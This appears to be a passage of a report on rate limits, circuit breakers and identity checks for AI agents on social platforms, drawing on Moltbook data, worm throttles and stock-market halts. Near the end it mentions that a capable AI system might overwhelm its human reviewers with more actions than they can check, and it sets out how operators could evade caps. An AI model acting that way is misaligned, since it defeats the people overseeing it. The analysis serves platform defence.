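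Asking existing members to vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem either. If an account needs three sponsors, someone with three false accounts can use them to sponsor any number of others. Douceur concluded that large networks need a trusted authority to certify identities. A social media company can act as that authority, but it still has to make sure nobody gets two identities. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur did not explain how.

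Extra accounts can also make up for people's reluctance to share a message. If a message has a reproduction number (R) of 0.5, posting it from one account leads to an average of two sharers, including that account. Posting it from 1,000 accounts leads to about 2,000, although R is still 0.5 and no account has posted more than once.

### What an extra account costs

Suppose an account costs p, the platform removes it after L days, and a cap allows it c messages a day. If the operator uses the full allowance, the account adds

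p / (c × L)

to the cost of each message. Most platforms check a new account by texting a code to a phone number, and there is a large market in codes for fake accounts. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, tracked daily prices in 197 countries and for more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, the average price of a code was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but only $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Jerusalem Post.

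The table applies the formula to the American and Japanese prices. The caps and lifetimes are only examples.

| Price of an account | Messages allowed per day | Days before removal | Account cost per 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.26 | 100 | 10 | $0.26 |
| $0.26 | 10 | 10 | $2.60 |
| $0.26 | 100 | 1 | $2.60 |
| $4.93 | 100 | 10 | $4.93 |
| $4.93 | 10 | 1 | $493 |

Removing fake accounts ten times sooner raises the operator's costs as much as making the cap ten times tighter, and it doesn't restrict honest users unless the platform removes them by mistake. The effects of the cap, the price of an account and how long it lasts multiply, so a cap that is almost useless by itself can matter a lot where accounts are expensive and short-lived.

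Working accounts may cost more than these prices suggest, because a code doesn't guarantee that the platform won't act against the account. Only about one in ten of the accounts that IntelEye bought worked, so each working account cost the firm about ten times the purchase price. But platforms are often slow to act. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on information operations, bought fake engagement in 2024 to test the platforms and found that most struggled to remove fake accounts. X removed half of those identified, which the centre counted as good progress.

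The Cambridge researchers believe that regulating SIM cards and enforcing identity checks would make fake accounts more expensive, according to Euronews (2025). The university attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to SIM costs and photo ID rules. A national law would be less effective on Facebook or Instagram, where an operator can register accounts in a country where they are cheap and use them to target people elsewhere. WhatsApp and Telegram display phone numbers, so operators want local ones, and prices for fake accounts on both apps tend to rise in countries about to hold national elections.

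### How many agents each operator had on Moltbook

In early February 2026, Moltbook claimed 1.5 million registered agents. In *Hacking Moltbook*, Wiz, a cloud security company that had found the site's database unprotected, counted only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. If Moltbook had enforced a cap of 100 comments a day per agent, the average owner could still have posted 8,800 comments a day. All the owners together could have posted 150 million, about 68 times as many as on the site's busiest day.

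But the average is misleading. Huamani (2026) reports in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* that Gal Nagli of Wiz said he had told his own agent to register a million accounts. If the 1.5 million included all of those accounts, everyone else averaged about 29. Most registered agents also did nothing. The site listed nearly 2.9 million by June, but De Marzo and colleagues found only about 185,000 that had been active by October.

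The number of agents per operator looks much lower in data on agents that researchers found on the site. For *MoltGraph*, Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026) used a program to collect public data on 11,874 agents and the 9,019 X accounts linked to them. Moltbook's founder, Matt Schlicht, had 2,328 agents linked to his X account, and nobody else had more than four. The researchers explain that he created many agents for maintenance and testing, but that is hard to believe of all 2,328, because the ten agents whose posts drew the most discussion are all among them. The data may show his name where the real owner was unknown.

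One person can also have several X accounts, so the data can't rule out larger groups. But if most active operators had only one or two agents, a cap per agent would have been close to a cap per person for nearly everyone. It would have failed only against people who registered agents in bulk, and they are the most important ones to stop. Nagli's million agents could have left 100 million comments a day without any agent breaking the rule.

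### Agents that act together

Mukherjee and colleagues also looked for coordination, which they defined as at least five agents commenting on or upvoting the same post within ten minutes. In data from 28 January to 26 February, they found 5,479 such episodes, which on average involved about nine agents and lasted four minutes. They then compared these posts with others from the same community and about the same time, matching on factors such as the author's activity.

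The coordinated posts received 506% more comments and upvotes in their first five days, or about six times as many. They also appeared 243% more often in snapshots of the site's feeds, which the researchers used as a rough measure of how many agents could see a post. Excluding accounts linked to running the site, the differences were 365% and 105%.

The researchers describe these differences as associations and do not claim that coordination caused them. Part of the difference in engagement comes from the definition, because the comments and upvotes that made a post count as coordinated also count towards its total. Posts in the data received about 1.8 comments on average. If the comparison posts got that many, and the coordinated posts got only the nine actions in an average episode, the difference would be about 400%. This estimate is rough because it ignores upvotes on the comparison posts,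 but it suggests that later effects may account for little of the 506%.

A good post can also attract five agents in ten minutes without anyone arranging it, because many Moltbook agents checked the site automatically and responded to new posts almost at once. The paper acknowledges that coordination can be harmless and that the spam labels it used to help find suspicious activity were unreliable. Its main figures use the definition of coordination that, out of six tested, gave the largest differences. The other five gave differences of 352% to 487% for engagement and 102% to 185% for visibility.

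The visibility result is also inconsistent with the dataset. The paper says that 87% of the 5,479 coordinated posts appeared in at least one snapshot. That would take about 4,800 appearances, but the whole dataset contains only 3,100. To find out whether coordination makes posts more visible, researchers would need to give extra votes to randomly chosen posts and compare them with posts left alone.

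Acting together also doesn't prove that accounts have the same operator. Li found conflicting evidence about the four accounts behind the flood of 5 February. On the 877 posts where more than one of them commented, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests a single script. But Li considers the variety of their comments evidence against a single operator. A platform that wanted to apply one limit to all four accounts would have had to rely on this kind of evidence, and a wrong guess would make unrelated users share a limit.

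### Where a cap could apply

A cap doesn't have to apply to accounts. The table compares the main alternatives.

| Where the cap applies | Who can see the activity | What it misses | Effect of open models and moving between platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | The platform | Operators with many accounts | Covers agents built on any model, but the operator gets a new allowance on each platform |
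| Operator | The platform, if it knows who owns each account | Hidden or borrowed accounts | Covers any model, but not other platforms unless they share identities |
| Platform, through a total for each post or target | The platform | The same message spread over many posts | Any model can write the different versions, and each platform counts only its own |
| Model provider | The company that runs the model, whichever platform its customer uses | Other providers' models, and how often a customer reuses a text | Does not cover models that operators run themselves |
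| Payment or network | Banks, phone companies and hosting firms | What the messages say and, in most cases, how many there are | Sees fewer payments if the operator runs an open model, but can follow some activity between platforms |

WhatsApp already has a form of operator cap, a single limit that applies to all the phone numbers in a company's account. This works because the company wants WhatsApp to recognise it as a business, whereas someone running fake personas wants to hide that one operator controls them all.

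A platform can cap the total attention a post receives without knowing who owns the accounts promoting it. The operator can get around this by spreading the message over many posts, and language models make it easy to word each one differently. A campaign could also use fake accounts to suppress someone else's accurate story, by promoting it until it triggered the platform's circuit breaker.

**Model providers** have the widest view of an operation that uses their models. In the campaign Anthropic described in 2025, one customer ran personas on both Facebook and X, so neither platform could see all of it. But a cap on how much text a customer can generate doesn't limit how many accounts post it. A customer can also open several accounts with the provider, so the Sybil problem comes back. Most importantly, a provider's cap doesn't cover open models that operators run themselves, so it would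 have missed all the campaigns in the New York Times investigation.

**Payment and network companies** see bills for phone numbers and servers, and some internet traffic. Encryption hides most of what the traffic contains, and a busy agent may look much like an ordinary business. These companies can help identify an operator after the fact, but they can't count messages accurately enough to enforce a daily limit.

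One company may soon control several of these points at once. Meta already owns Moltbook and has its own AI agent, Muse. Mark Zuckerberg has said he wants "billions of Muses in a network at scale", according to *Zuckerberg Wants To Build A Giant Online Network Of AI Agents* (Yildirim, 2026). Meta would run both the platform and the model on such a network and would probably know who owned each agent, so it could put one cap on everything a person's agents did there. But it would have a commercial reason to keep that cap loose, since Zuckerberg wants the network to grow as quickly as possible. Meta also couldn't limit what other companies' agents did elsewhere.

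### Identifiers for agents

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues (2024) propose an identifier for each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Others who deal with the system could use the identifier to look up information such as its safety certifications or whom to contact if something goes wrong. They think identifiers are most justified for systems that could have a large effect on the world, such as those that make payments or contact real people.

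An identifier for each instance doesn't solve the Sybil problem by itself, because an operator can get another identifier by starting another instance. For a cap to hold, all of those identifiers must be linked to one person or company. Chan and colleagues discuss such a link, which they call identity binding, in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025). With it, a platform could add up the activity of all 88 agents and apply one limit to the total.

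Moltbook has the beginnings of such a system. When Meta bought the site, Meta executive Vishal Shah wrote in an internal message that the Moltbook team had established "a registry where agents are verified and tethered to human owners", according to Tech Newsday's *Meta acquires AI agent network Moltbook*. By June 2026 the site listed about 207,000 agents as verified by a person, or 7% of those registered. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether the registry reduced spam or manipulation. Since operators prove ownership through an X account, the registry can't limit a person's agents any better than X limits a person's accounts.

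An identifier can also point to the wrong operator. Moltbook's exposed database contained 1.5 million of the secret tokens that agents used to prove their identity, and anyone with a token could post as that agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* warns that weak verification combined with mistakes like this exposure lets people impersonate agents on a large scale. Under an operator cap, someone with stolen tokens could use up other people's allowances instead of their own.

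### Credentials for people

In *Personhood Credentials*, Adler and colleagues (2024) propose a digital credential that proves its holder is a real person without revealing which one. A government or another trusted organisation would issue each person at most one. When the holder signs up to a service, the credential produces a pseudonym for that service only. The service can tell if the holder uses the same credential to open another account, but it can't link the holder's activity there to their activity elsewhere, even with the issuer's help.

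If Moltbook had allowed 100 comments a day per credential, someone with 88 agents could have posted 100 comments a day instead of 8,800. If it had accepted credentials from three issuers, the same person might have posted 300. Either way, the number of people would limit the total, so running more agents wouldn't raise it.

The credential doesn't show that a person wrote a message. Its holder could give it to an agent, which Adler and colleagues see as a possible benefit because the agent could then prove that it acts for a real person. An operator who wanted 1,000 identities would have to borrow or steal credentials from 1,000 people. If people lent their credentials for $10 each, an identity would still cost 38 times as much as an American phone verification. The real price is unknown and could be much lower in poor countries.

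### Charging for messages

Charging for each message requires no proof of identity, because opening more accounts doesn't reduce the bill. At a tenth of a cent per message, someone who sends 50 a day would pay $1.50 a month. The average Moltbook operator in the earlier example would pay $8.80 a day for 8,800 comments, whether they came from one agent or 88.

A price per message would stop a campaign only if it exceeded what each message is worth to the operator. If one scam message in 100,000 brings in $500, each message earns half a cent on average, so a price of one cent would make the scam unprofitable. A government that wants to influence an election doesn't need to make a profit, and could pay $10,000 for a million messages.

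A platform can require computation instead of money. An old proposal for email would have made the sender's computer solve a small puzzle for each message. Douceur's result applies here too, because a well-funded operator can buy more computing power, while someone with an old phone has to wait. Charging for accounts instead of messages would be easier on people who post a lot, but the operator could then spread the cost over every message an account sends before the platform removes it.

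### Privacy, anonymity and exclusion

Tying agents to people requires somebody to keep records, which could be leaked or misused. Moltbook's database exposed the email addresses of more than 17,000 owners, along with private messages between agents. A register of everyone who runs an agent would be a much more attractive target for thieves and for governments that want to find their critics. Personhood credentials reduce this risk because the platform doesn't need to know owners' names, although people still have to trust the issuer to check their identity and keep its records safe.

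Anonymity also protects operators who break the rules. If nobody can connect a person's pseudonyms, a platform can't warn others about a spammer it has banned, and the same person gets a full allowance on every platform. A limit of 100 messages a day on each of 20 platforms adds up to 2,000. Identifiers that lead back to a named operator would allow a shared limit and make it easier to hold someone responsible for a harmful campaign, but they would also expose a dissident who uses an agent to publish criticism. A platform can't fully protect anonymity and also get the benefits of traceable identifiers. For ordinary posting, the anonymous credential seems the better choice, since enforcing a limit only requires checking whether two accounts belong to the same person.

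Identity checks can also exclude people who have no official documents, and charges fall hardest on the poor. If platforms required credentials only from agents, an operator could register its agents as people. A better option is to let anyone post a little without a credential and raise the limit for those who have one. The free allowance would have to be small, because an operator can multiply it by opening more accounts. If accounts cost $0.26 and last ten days, sending 1,000 messages would cost $5.20 with a daily limit of five free messages per account, but only $0.26 with a daily limit of 100. The lower limit would also restrict people without documents to five messages a day.

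## What would speed and reach limits for agents look like, and what would they cost?

Engineers and regulators have slowed software down before. In the early 2000s, researchers built throttles to slow the spread of computer worms, and stock exchanges still halt trading by both people and programs when prices fall too fast. Both kinds of limit seem to work best when set far above normal activity, and a tight limit went badly wrong in China's stock market. Proposals for AI agents draw on both precedents, but so far they are only designs, without results.

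### Throttling computer worms

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another with little or no human help. An infected computer tries to contact as many new machines as it can, while a healthy one mostly returns to machines it has contacted recently. In *Throttling Viruses* (2002), Williamson proposed using this difference to slow worms automatically, because they spread much faster than people could respond.

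*Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) describes a working limit on how fast a computer can connect to new machines. The throttle keeps a list of the last five machines the computer contacted, and connections to those go through at once. Requests to other machines wait in a queue, and the throttle releases one a second. If the queue reaches 100 requests, the throttle blocks all new connections.

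A program that tries r new machines a second adds about r − 1 requests to the queue each second, so the queue fills after roughly

100 / (r − 1) seconds.

At 20 attempts a second, the throttle's queue should fill in 5.3 seconds, and in the real test it took 5.4. The throttle stopped Nimda, a fast worm that had spread widely on the internet, in a quarter of a second, after letting through one connection. But a worm that tried two new machines a second could have contacted about 100 before the queue filled, and one that tried only one a second would never have filled it. Fake personas that act slowly could stay below a rate cap in the same way.

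The throttle delays excess connections instead of refusing them, so a legitimate program slowed by mistake usually waits only a second or so. In early trials, researchers who installed it reported no problems. It also didn't mistake any of the legitimate traffic recorded on the company's network for a worm. The gap between normal and harmful behaviour is less clear on social networks, because some people share as much as bots do.

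The share of computers that have a throttle matters as much as the throttle's design. Twycross and Williamson released the Nimda worm on an isolated network of 16 computers, where it took just over 20 minutes to infect them all. Throttles on a quarter or half of the computers barely changed that time. With throttles on three-quarters, the worm had infected about half of the computers after 20 minutes and still hadn't reached all of them after 70. It didn't spread at all when every computer had one.

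A throttle keeps an infected computer from infecting others, but it doesn't protect a healthy one. In *Taxonomy and Effectiveness of Worm Defense Strategies*, Brumley, Liu and colleagues (2005) calculated that if a fraction α of computers can't pass a worm on, the worm spreads more slowly by a factor of 1 / (1 − α). It spreads half as fast when half of the computers have throttles and a tenth as fast when 90% do. The formula predicts that with three-quarters coverage, a 20-minute outbreak would take 80 minutes, which fits the test at that coverage. It fits the test with half coverage less well, perhaps because the network was so small.

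Brumley and colleagues also point out that owners have little incentive to install a throttle, because computers with one are just as likely to be infected by the worm. A social platform can avoid this problem internally by limiting every account on its server, but the problem remains between platforms. For example, a rate cap on the iLands agents would have somewhat reduced activity on iLands while mainly benefiting people who had never used the site.

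### Trading halts and the magnet effect

US exchanges introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for another 15 if it falls 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day.

China adopted tighter thresholds in January 2016. A 5% fall in an index of 300 large companies halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell 5%, then reached the 7% limit seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January that took one minute, according to DW, and the market closed less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the rule the same day. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) quoted the regulator's spokesman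 as denying that the rule was the main reason for the slump, but admitting that its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect".

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) uses a model of optimistic and pessimistic investors to show that a trading halt can help cause the fall that triggers it. The optimists would normally borrow to buy more shares. A halt would leave them with debts and shares they couldn't sell, so they start selling as the price nears the threshold. Their selling pushes the price down further and makes the halt more likely, which traders call the magnet effect.

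Several studies of real markets support the model. *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order‐driven markets* (Xiang and Lu, 2023) analysed more than 30 million observations from the Chinese halts and found that prices tended to fall further as they approached a threshold. The effect was stronger for the all-day halt than for the 15-minute one. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Kim, Suardi and Zhao) concluded that the halts had failed to stabilise the market and had delayed its settling on a price. Between 2013 and 2020, prices of S&P 500 futures in the US also became more volatile as the market neared a threshold, according to *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* (Vereckey).

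The US halts of March 2020 are the main evidence on the other side. The market hit the 7% threshold four times in ten days at the start of the pandemic. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. The group consisted of representatives of the exchanges and their industry regulator, with advisers from large trading firms, so it was partly judging its own rules. But *Circuit breakers and market quality* also found that traders tended to hold back just before those halts instead of rushing to sell. The later version of the magnet-effect paper, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), finds that a circuit breaker can make investors better or worse off overall, depending on how much of their trading is irrational speculation.

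None of these studies involved sharing content. The magnet effect may be weaker for sharing, because someone who has to wait an hour to share a post loses very little, while an investor can lose a fortune during a trading halt. But a paid campaigner with a deadline has more to lose by waiting, as the investor does. If 1,000 shares in an hour would send a post to review, the campaigner could have hundreds of agents share it in the same second, before the server reacts, or stop at 999 and start again with a reworded copy.

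Hui Chen, who co-wrote the paper, told Vereckey that regulators should set wider thresholds in markets that are normally more volatile. He also said they should look for direct signs that a market has stopped working, rather than relying on the price alone. On a social platform, such signs might include hundreds of accounts sharing a post within seconds. The 2017 version of the paper warns that calibrating a circuit breaker with data from before it exists will underestimate how often it will trigger, because the circuit breaker itself changes behaviour.

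### Proposals for AI agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) discuss circuit breakers for agents in *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper. They worry that many agents working together could acquire abilities that no single agent has. They propose confining agents to controlled markets, where software would monitor for warning signs such as a sudden increase in transactions between agents or one group taking over an unusual amount of resources.

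The response would be tiered. The mildest tier would raise the cost of transactions or impose a rate cap, but only for the fastest agents or the affected part of the market. The most severe would pause all non-essential activity. Any halt would alert someone to analyse the problem, and full activity would resume once they had classified it and, if necessary, contained it.

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest a very small tax on each interaction between agents, to discourage spam, and a higher fee for adding redundant material to a shared database. An agent whose contribution was 95% redundant would pay much more than one that added something new. On a social platform, a similar fee could discourage agents from posting the same comment thousands of times. It would work less well against false stories, which can be original.

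*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report commissioned by Australia's industry department, is written for organisations that already use agents. It recommends hard limits on how fast each agent can act, how often it can use tools and how many resources it can consume in total. The organisation that runs the agent would set these limits, so they would catch mistakes but not deliberate abuse by that organisation.

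A limit on each agent can miss problems that arise from thousands of agents acting together. To detect them, someone would have to map which agents influence which and look for concentrations of power across the whole population. A platform can do this for its own agents, but Reid and colleagues find that nobody has the visibility or infrastructure to do it on the open internet. A cascade that crossed several platforms would also not be easy to halt. No organisation has brought the operators of shared systems together to plan for one, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered a halt that interrupted everyone else.

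Neither proposal gives a number for any threshold, and Reid and colleagues acknowledge that choosing one is difficult. China's experience suggests that choosing thresholds is the hardest part of the design, because a rule there with the same structure as the American one failed within four days.

A circuit breaker also can't undo harm that is complete before it triggers. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two US Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, use a mathematical model of agents in finance to prove that monitoring and intervention can't replace prevention when the harm is irreversible. The proof assumes that a reviewer can't intercept the harmful action, which is nearly the same as assuming the conclusion. But the assumption fits some posts. If an agent publishes someone's home address, slowing the reshares doesn't undo the exposure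 to people who have already seen it.

### Limits already built into GitHub

GitHub, a site where programmers store and develop code, already limits agents that work on software projects. According to GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls*, a workflow can by default assign a task to only one agent and start only one further workflow.

In GitHub's example, one workflow would start three agents and each of those would start three more, so the number of agents would grow exponentially. This is a reproduction number (R) of 3, with agents in place of sharers. The tenth round alone would have 59,049 agents. A limit of one new agent each keeps R at 1 or below, so activity can continue but can't multiply.

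Other rules work like a depth cap. A comment or issue posted by a workflow doesn't trigger another workflow, which prevents endless loops. GitHub also imposes a ten-second delay between agent assignments and a five-second delay between workflow launches. Project owners can't turn these delays off, but they can raise the limit of one. If they raise it to three, the delays only postpone the growth.

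Owners can also require a person to approve sensitive actions, or limit how often each user can start a workflow. By default, this limit exempts anyone with permission to change the project. The exemption makes sense because the rules mainly protect owners from their own runaway software, whereas a spammer wants the software to keep running. GitHub's documentation gives no figures on how many runaway workflows the limits have prevented.

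### One design worked through

A social platform could combine these ideas into three limits. The numbers below are examples that a real platform would have to test. The limits apply to every account, because an operator could evade agent-only limits by registering its agents as people. If the platform knows that several accounts have the same operator, those accounts share one allowance.

| Limit | Trigger | What the server does | Who responds, and how quickly |
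|---|---|---|---|
| Probation | Someone opens an account | For 14 days, allows 20 posts or messages a day and queues the rest | If the queue reaches 100, the server pauses the account and a reviewer checks it within a day |
| Breadth cap on unsolicited messages | A message to strangers | Allows five recipients at once, and blocks new contacts when 20 first messages in a month have had no reply | A reviewer answers requests for an exemption within two days |
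| Circuit breaker | 1,000 reshares in an hour from accounts past probation, plus a sign of automation | Delays every further reshare by an hour | A reviewer decides within two hours whether to stop the spread or lift the delay |

**Probation** works like the worm throttle but releases queued posts much more slowly. In the Moltbook flood, the busiest account averaged about 32 comments a minute. At that speed, a new account would use up its allowance and fill the queue in under four minutes. An account that posted 20 times a day would never fill it. Replies to people who wrote first don't count toward the allowance, so a new user can still hold a conversation.

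**The cap on unsolicited messages** adapts WhatsApp's test of limits on messages to people who don't reply. If a fraction q of strangers reply promptly, an account can contact an average of

20 / (1 − q)

of them in a month. An agent that gets replies from 2% can contact about 20 people, one that gets replies from half can contact 40, and one that gets replies from 90% can contact 200. The cap is therefore tightest on senders whom nobody answers. An operator with 1,000 unlinked accounts could still contact more than 20,000 strangers.

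**The circuit breaker** has to slow the post before anyone reviews it. Suppose a post has an R of 2, each generation of sharing takes ten minutes, and the breaker triggers at about 1,000 sharers. The one-hour delay then lengthens each generation to 70 minutes.

| Time until the reviewer decides | Total sharers without the delay | Total sharers with the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 8,000 | 1,000 |
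| 1 hour | 64,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 hours | 4.1 million | 2,000 |

The delay gives the reviewer two hours to decide instead of minutes, but the reviewer must still meet that deadline because the delay doesn't change R. If nobody decides in time, the delay ends automatically. This rule comes from another defence against worms, proposed in *Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis Under Dynamic Quarantine Defense* (2003), which blocks a suspicious computer at once and releases it after a short time, even if nobody has inspected it. Innocent users then never wait long for an overworked reviewer.

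Reshares from accounts on probation don't count towards the 1,000. The platform should also ignore them when it decides which posts to promote. Otherwise, an operator could use new accounts to make a post popular without triggering a review.

### Emergency alerts and accessibility tools

An agent that sends flood warnings can look a lot like a spammer because it may be new, it writes to thousands of strangers at once, and few of them reply. Under the cap on unsolicited messages, it could warn only about 20 of a town's 10,000 residents.

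Supporters of limits can answer that public authorities could register their agents in advance, and that people who sign up for warnings are not strangers. The circuit breaker delays only reshares, so an authority's own followers would still see its posts immediately. These answers don't cover volunteers who set up an agent during the flood to match stranded people with boats. Exemptions also create a risk, because anyone who took over an exempt account could send a false evacuation order to the whole town.

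Limits could also restrict people who use agents as accessibility tools. Someone who can't type may rely on an agent to write and send every message, and the server can't easily tell those messages from spam. A limit of twenty messages a day may be too low for this person, even if replies don't count. The platform could exempt disabled users, but they would then have to disclose a disability to communicate normally. It could instead raise the limit for anyone who asks, without requiring a reason. Disabled users would then not have to disclose anything, but a spammer's agents could request a higher limit too.

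### False alarms

Most posts that spread quickly are harmless. Of the 12.1 million widely reshared Facebook posts in González-Bailón and colleagues' data, about one in 106 had been rated false. If Facebook had sent every post to review once it reached 100 reshares, its reviewers would have checked about 105 other posts for each one rated false. Some of those others were probably false too, since fact-checkers can't check everything.

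The data cover seven months, so reviewers would have had to check roughly 56,000 posts a day. At five minutes each, that would take about 585 people working eight-hour shifts, for US users alone. Reviewing only posts that reach 1,000 reshares and show a sign of automation would reduce the workload but miss some falsehoods.

Agents could make false alarms more common. Many of them use the same few language models and check for news automatically, so a real earthquake could lead thousands of unrelated agents to share the same report within seconds, which is the pattern the circuit breaker was designed to catch.

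Supporters can reply that a false alarm does little harm if it only delays reshares for up to two hours. The worm throttle's mistakes were tolerable for the same reason, since it delayed connections instead of dropping them. But an hour's delay matters more for breaking news than a second's delay does for a web page.

Reviewers can also become overloaded. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a highly capable AI system might overwhelm its human reviewers by taking more actions than they can check. In the design above, an operator could push hundreds of harmless posts over the threshold while releasing a falsehood. If the reviewers fell behind, the delay on the falsehood would expire before they had checked it. The platform could hold posts until someone had checked them, but the operator could then flood the reviewers to block real news for days.

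### Deliberate triggering by opponents

Someone who wants to suppress an accurate story could have agents share it until the circuit breaker triggers, for example to delay a damaging story on the last evening of an election campaign. At $0.26 for an American phone verification, 1,000 accounts would cost only about $260, though the operator would also have to keep them active through 14 days of probation.

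The platform can limit the damage by exempting a story from further delays once a reviewer has cleared it. It could prioritise posts from news organisations with a good record, although this would favour established outlets over individual witnesses. Removing the fake shares from the count would be better still, if the platform could identify them in time.

Keeping the threshold secret would make it harder to trigger deliberately. Tomašev and colleagues recommend hiding the details of monitoring from the agents in their proposed markets for a similar reason. But on a social platform, secrecy would also prevent users from checking whether the company applied the rule fairly. As a compromise, the company could publish the rule but vary the exact threshold at random, say between 800 and 1,200 reshares. An operator then couldn't safely stop at 999, and nobody would have a fixed number to rush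 towards.

### Advantages for large companies

A two-hour deadline requires a reviewer on duty day and night. Covering all 168 hours of the week with just one reviewer at a time takes more than four full-time employees. A company the size of Meta could easily afford this, but a platform with ten staff might have to close or turn agents away.

Probation also favours established agents. A new company's customer service agent could start at most 280 conversations in its first two weeks, while an older competitor's agent would have no such limit. A platform that runs its own agents might be tempted to exempt them.

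Limits can put careful operators at a disadvantage too. Tomašev and colleagues note that safety checks take time and money, so customers may prefer cheaper, faster agents without them. They suggest certifying safer agents so their operators could charge more. Certification would help only if customers valued it, and a large company could afford it more easily than a student.

Supporters can reply that a short probation on equal terms is a small barrier, especially if it also applies to the platform's own agents. Small platforms could share a review service or have a longer deadline. Newcomers may benefit, since people who receive less spam are more likely to answer a stranger. Without limits, whoever can afford to send the most messages has the advantage.

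### Burdens on lawful speech

These limits would mostly delay lawful activity. A campaign group might use an agent to invite supporters to a protest, and news of the protest might spread in a burst that looks automated. The people who shared it would have to wait an hour for their posts to appear. Facebook users who stopped seeing reshares knew less about the news, so delaying reshares could leave people less informed, if only for a few hours.

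Supporters can reply that nobody loses the right to publish. The author's followers still see the original post, and anyone can write about the same subject in a new one. Deleting posts and banning accounts are much harsher, and platforms already do both. Probation and the cap on unsolicited messages apply regardless of what a message says, so the platform doesn't have to decide what is true.

That last argument doesn't apply to the circuit breaker, which ends with a reviewer judging the content. The reviewer's employer may have political interests, and a government could press the company to take the full two hours over stories it disliked. The best safeguard may be a public record of every delay, with the reason, the length and the decision. Outsiders could check whether posts from one political side waited longer or were delayed more often. Operators would also study the record to learn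 what triggers a review. The company might therefore publish it a month late, but an election could be over by then.
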